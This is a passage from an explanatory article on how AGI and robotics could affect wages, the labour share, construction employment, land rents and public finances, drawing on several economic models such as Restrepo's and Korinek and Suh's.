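| 4,000 | 2,200 | 2 | 9% | 1,265 | 6.3 | 50% |
| 40,000 | 20,200 | 2 | 1% | 4,000 | 20 | 50% |

When machines can build, output grows while wages stay flat, so the labour share shrinks towards zero. In the last row, workers earn ten times as much if machines can't build, but the economy produces only a fifth as much.

### Could wages fall?

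In the example, automation doubles the wage from 1 to 2. Restrepo shows that total wages can't be lower with AGI than without it, as long as people and computing power are the only scarce resources. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, moving them to the zone would raise total output, which can't happen if the economy is already efficient.

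This guarantee covers workers only as a group, so people with a particular skill can still lose. It also compares full automation with no automation. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that today's workers start from partial automation and might not gain from the move to full automation.

The table shows how workers could lose. Suppose computing power has already reached 4,000 when engineers learn how to automate building. The wage immediately falls 68 per cent, from 6.3 to 2, though that is still twice what workers earned without machines. Restrepo expects sudden drops like this when the limit on automation is know-how, and a smoother path when it is computing power. Construction looks closer to the first case, because AI is far more advanced than the robots. Electricians' pay could rise for years because they are the scarcest workers on site, then fall sharply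 once robots can do the wiring.

Robots can also lower wages by drawing investment away from the tools that workers use. If robots earn a better return than excavators with drivers, investors put less money into excavators, and each driver produces less. In a simple model by Trammell and Korinek, doubling the efficiency of robots cuts wages by 29 per cent if a third of the income from the work people do goes to the owners of the equipment. Wages rise only if the technology that people use improves fast enough to make up for this.

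### What if some physical work stays human?

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, replies that physical work may be much harder to automate than thinking. The roboticist Hans Moravec's paradox is that machines are bad at things people find easy, such as picking up a cable, and good at things people find hard, such as mathematics.

The right-hand side of the table illustrates Bara's main result. If machines can never do some essential physical task, workers keep a constant share of income and their wages grow with output. Human work also persists if machines could do the task but computing power stops growing before there is enough to automate it. If computing power keeps growing and every task has a finite cost, machines eventually take over physical work too, though later than office work.

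In Bara's numerical example, machines can take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. These dates aren't a forecast. The example has only about 500,000 workers, and it treats an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second as capacity per year. It also puts the labour share in year 100 at zero, whereas Restrepo's formula gives about 17 per cent.

The share stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive work is exactly one. If the elasticity were below one, as it is between weak links, workers' share would rise towards 100 per cent, and output would approach a ceiling.

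It is hard to think of a building task that no machine could ever do. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) notes that people have used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures, perform surgery and, since the 1940s, handle radioactive material. These machines could do skilled work once a person controlled them, which suggests that the main obstacle to automation is control. Tasks that are hard to automate seem more likely to be automated late than never.

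Computing power might also grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues report that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent around the late 1990s to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. Chips for AI have done much better. According to Trammell and Korinek, the total capacity of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, although much of that growth comes from buying more chips.

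### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing power they require and assume that machines take over the least demanding ones first. Automation at first raises wages because workers concentrate on the remaining tasks. Later, wages fall as workers crowd into the few tasks left. In one of their examples, machines have ten times the productive capacity of the workforce. Wages climb until machines do about 83 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent.

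Investment, by contrast, raises wages, because adding machines makes the work that only people can do more valuable. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, and the economists simulate four cases.

| How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
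| All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Many tasks at once, but some always need people | Collapse, then start to recover after about 9 years |

With these parameters, the wage after full automation is about 64 per cent lower than at the start, while the economy grows by 18 per cent a year. That wage is exactly what workers would earn if machines could do nothing, so the fall is consistent with Restrepo's guarantee. The size of the fall is very uncertain. Trammell and Korinek, one of whom also co-authored the simulations, show that other assumptions fit the same economic data equally well but give a different final wage.

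Wages can rise forever if some tasks always need people and machines don't take over the others too quickly. Korinek and Suh's formulas give a long-run limit of about 18 per cent of the remaining tasks automated each year, with wages growing fastest at a rate of about 9 per cent. Jones and Tonetti's simulations start at rates of 1.7 and 4 per cent, so somewhat faster automation could be good for workers. A robot that suddenly learned most manual jobs could easily push automation past the limit.

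Limited land and minerals make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply that receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the slowest of the four cases. Automating research has the opposite effect, because better technology can raise everyone's pay, even after wages have collapsed. They don't model the two effects together, so it isn't clear which would be larger.

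A society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge or priest, even if machines could do them. In the 20-year case, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start holding automation back in year 14. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all of what it could have produced.

### Would builders lose their jobs from the start?

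If AI could do every remote job tomorrow, firms would want robots, chips and automated factories, and people would have to build most of them. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. He thinks the prices of physical goods would rise at first, idle factories would restart, and factories would plausibly employ more people during the boom.

This hiring boom is a conjecture. His argument is based on the model of the transition in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, which assumes that robots and AI can replace workers in every industry from the start. The model doesn't include human employment, so it can't be used to test whether the boom would happen.

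Korinek and Suh reach a gloomier result for tasks that need specialised machines. When such tasks suddenly become possible to automate, people keep doing them until someone builds the machines. Each new machine lowers wages until machines do all of those tasks, after which wages start to rise again. But their analysis doesn't treat construction as a separate industry, so it leaves out the extra demand for people to build the machines and factories.

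Both could be right at different times. Early on, when robots are rare, building would probably grow faster than machines could take over the work, so construction workers should do well. Data centre construction is already producing a mild version of this boom.

High wages for builders might last only a few years. Binder's model projects more than 20 million robots after about four years if factories run day and night. Working around the clock, those robots could put in as many hours as 84 million people on 40-hour weeks, about ten times the US construction workforce. They would do many other jobs too, so only some of those hours would go to construction.

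Office workers would fare worse, because the boom begins with AI taking over their work. A displaced accountant could learn to carry drywall within a week, but by the time she qualified as an electrician, robots might be doing the wiring. Higher prices would also reduce what construction workers could buy with their wages. Housebuilders would have to compete with factories for crews, so homes could become scarcer for a while.

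### Who receives the income?

In Restrepo's model, almost all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power, but land could change that result. Trammell and Korinek report that owners of natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income today. If landowners kept a 5 per cent share under full automation, capital's share would rise from about a third to 95 per cent. But if machines were a poor substitute for land, landowners would eventually receive nearly all income.

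Competition for land also weakens the guarantee on wages. Workers setting up a zone without AGI would have to outbid robot factories for the site. Restrepo shows that wages and rents combined would still rise, but a bricklayer who rents a flat could be worse off.

Energy is less likely to stay scarce. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth at more than 5,000 times the rate at which people use it, according to Trammell and Korinek. Owners of power stations and grid connections could still earn a great deal in the years before others build enough to compete.

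Falling wages could slow automation down, because workers' savings help to pay for it. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study when automation no longer depends on those savings. Suppose the next round of automation costs 150. Machine owners earn 400 and save 30 per cent, or 120, while workers earn 600 and save 10 per cent, or 60. The owners need some of the workers' savings to pay for it. If the owners' income rises to 500, they save 150 and can pay for it alone, a point the economists call "breakaway".

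An economy can move closer to breakaway even if automation reduces total output. In the example, workers' income could fall from 600 to 480 and total income from 1,000 to 980, and the owners could still finance the next round. Workers may gain or lose in a breakaway. More artificial labour lowers their total income if it is a close substitute for people, and raises it if it isn't. People may also hold fewer jobs while average pay in the remaining jobs stays the same or rises. These results are theoretical and assume that each group saves a fixed share of its income.

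Governments depend on wages too, because most European countries tax labour more heavily than capital. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model a fairly modest advance, in which machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in private firms and 2.5 per cent in public services. In their model, output in the European Union grows by 12 per cent. But if tax rates stay the same and public services keep up with demand, the yearly deficit grows by nearly 1 per cent of value added.

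The effect on the deficit depends on how much governments expand public services. If they keep services the same, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 per cent of value added. In the main scenario, they could expand services by 7.3 per cent without adding to the deficit, but people would want 11.3 per cent more. If foreigners supply all the new capital, much of the extra income leaves the country, and the deficit grows even if services stay the same.

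Bastani and colleagues assume that everyone who wants a job has one, and that firms can get as much capital as they need at a constant cost. Wages rise in their main scenario, but fall if the amount of capital is fixed. They leave out extra benefits for people who lose their jobs, which would add to the deficit.

With near-total automation, governments would have to tax income from capital or land to raise much money, but there would be far more of it to tax. In the last row of the earlier table, machines can build, workers earn 200 in total, and the owners of computing power receive 20,000. A 10 per cent tax on the owners' income would raise 2,000, or 20 for each worker. With the wage of 2, each worker would have 22, more than the 20 they would earn if building still needed people. This assumes that the tax doesn't reduce investment or drive it abroad.

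Restrepo suggests either redistributing the gains through a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. The harder problem may be political. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power. Binder compares a fully automated country to an oil state, whose rulers can ignore people they don't need as taxpayers or soldiers. Workers would probably have a better chance to secure a share of the income while employers still needed them.
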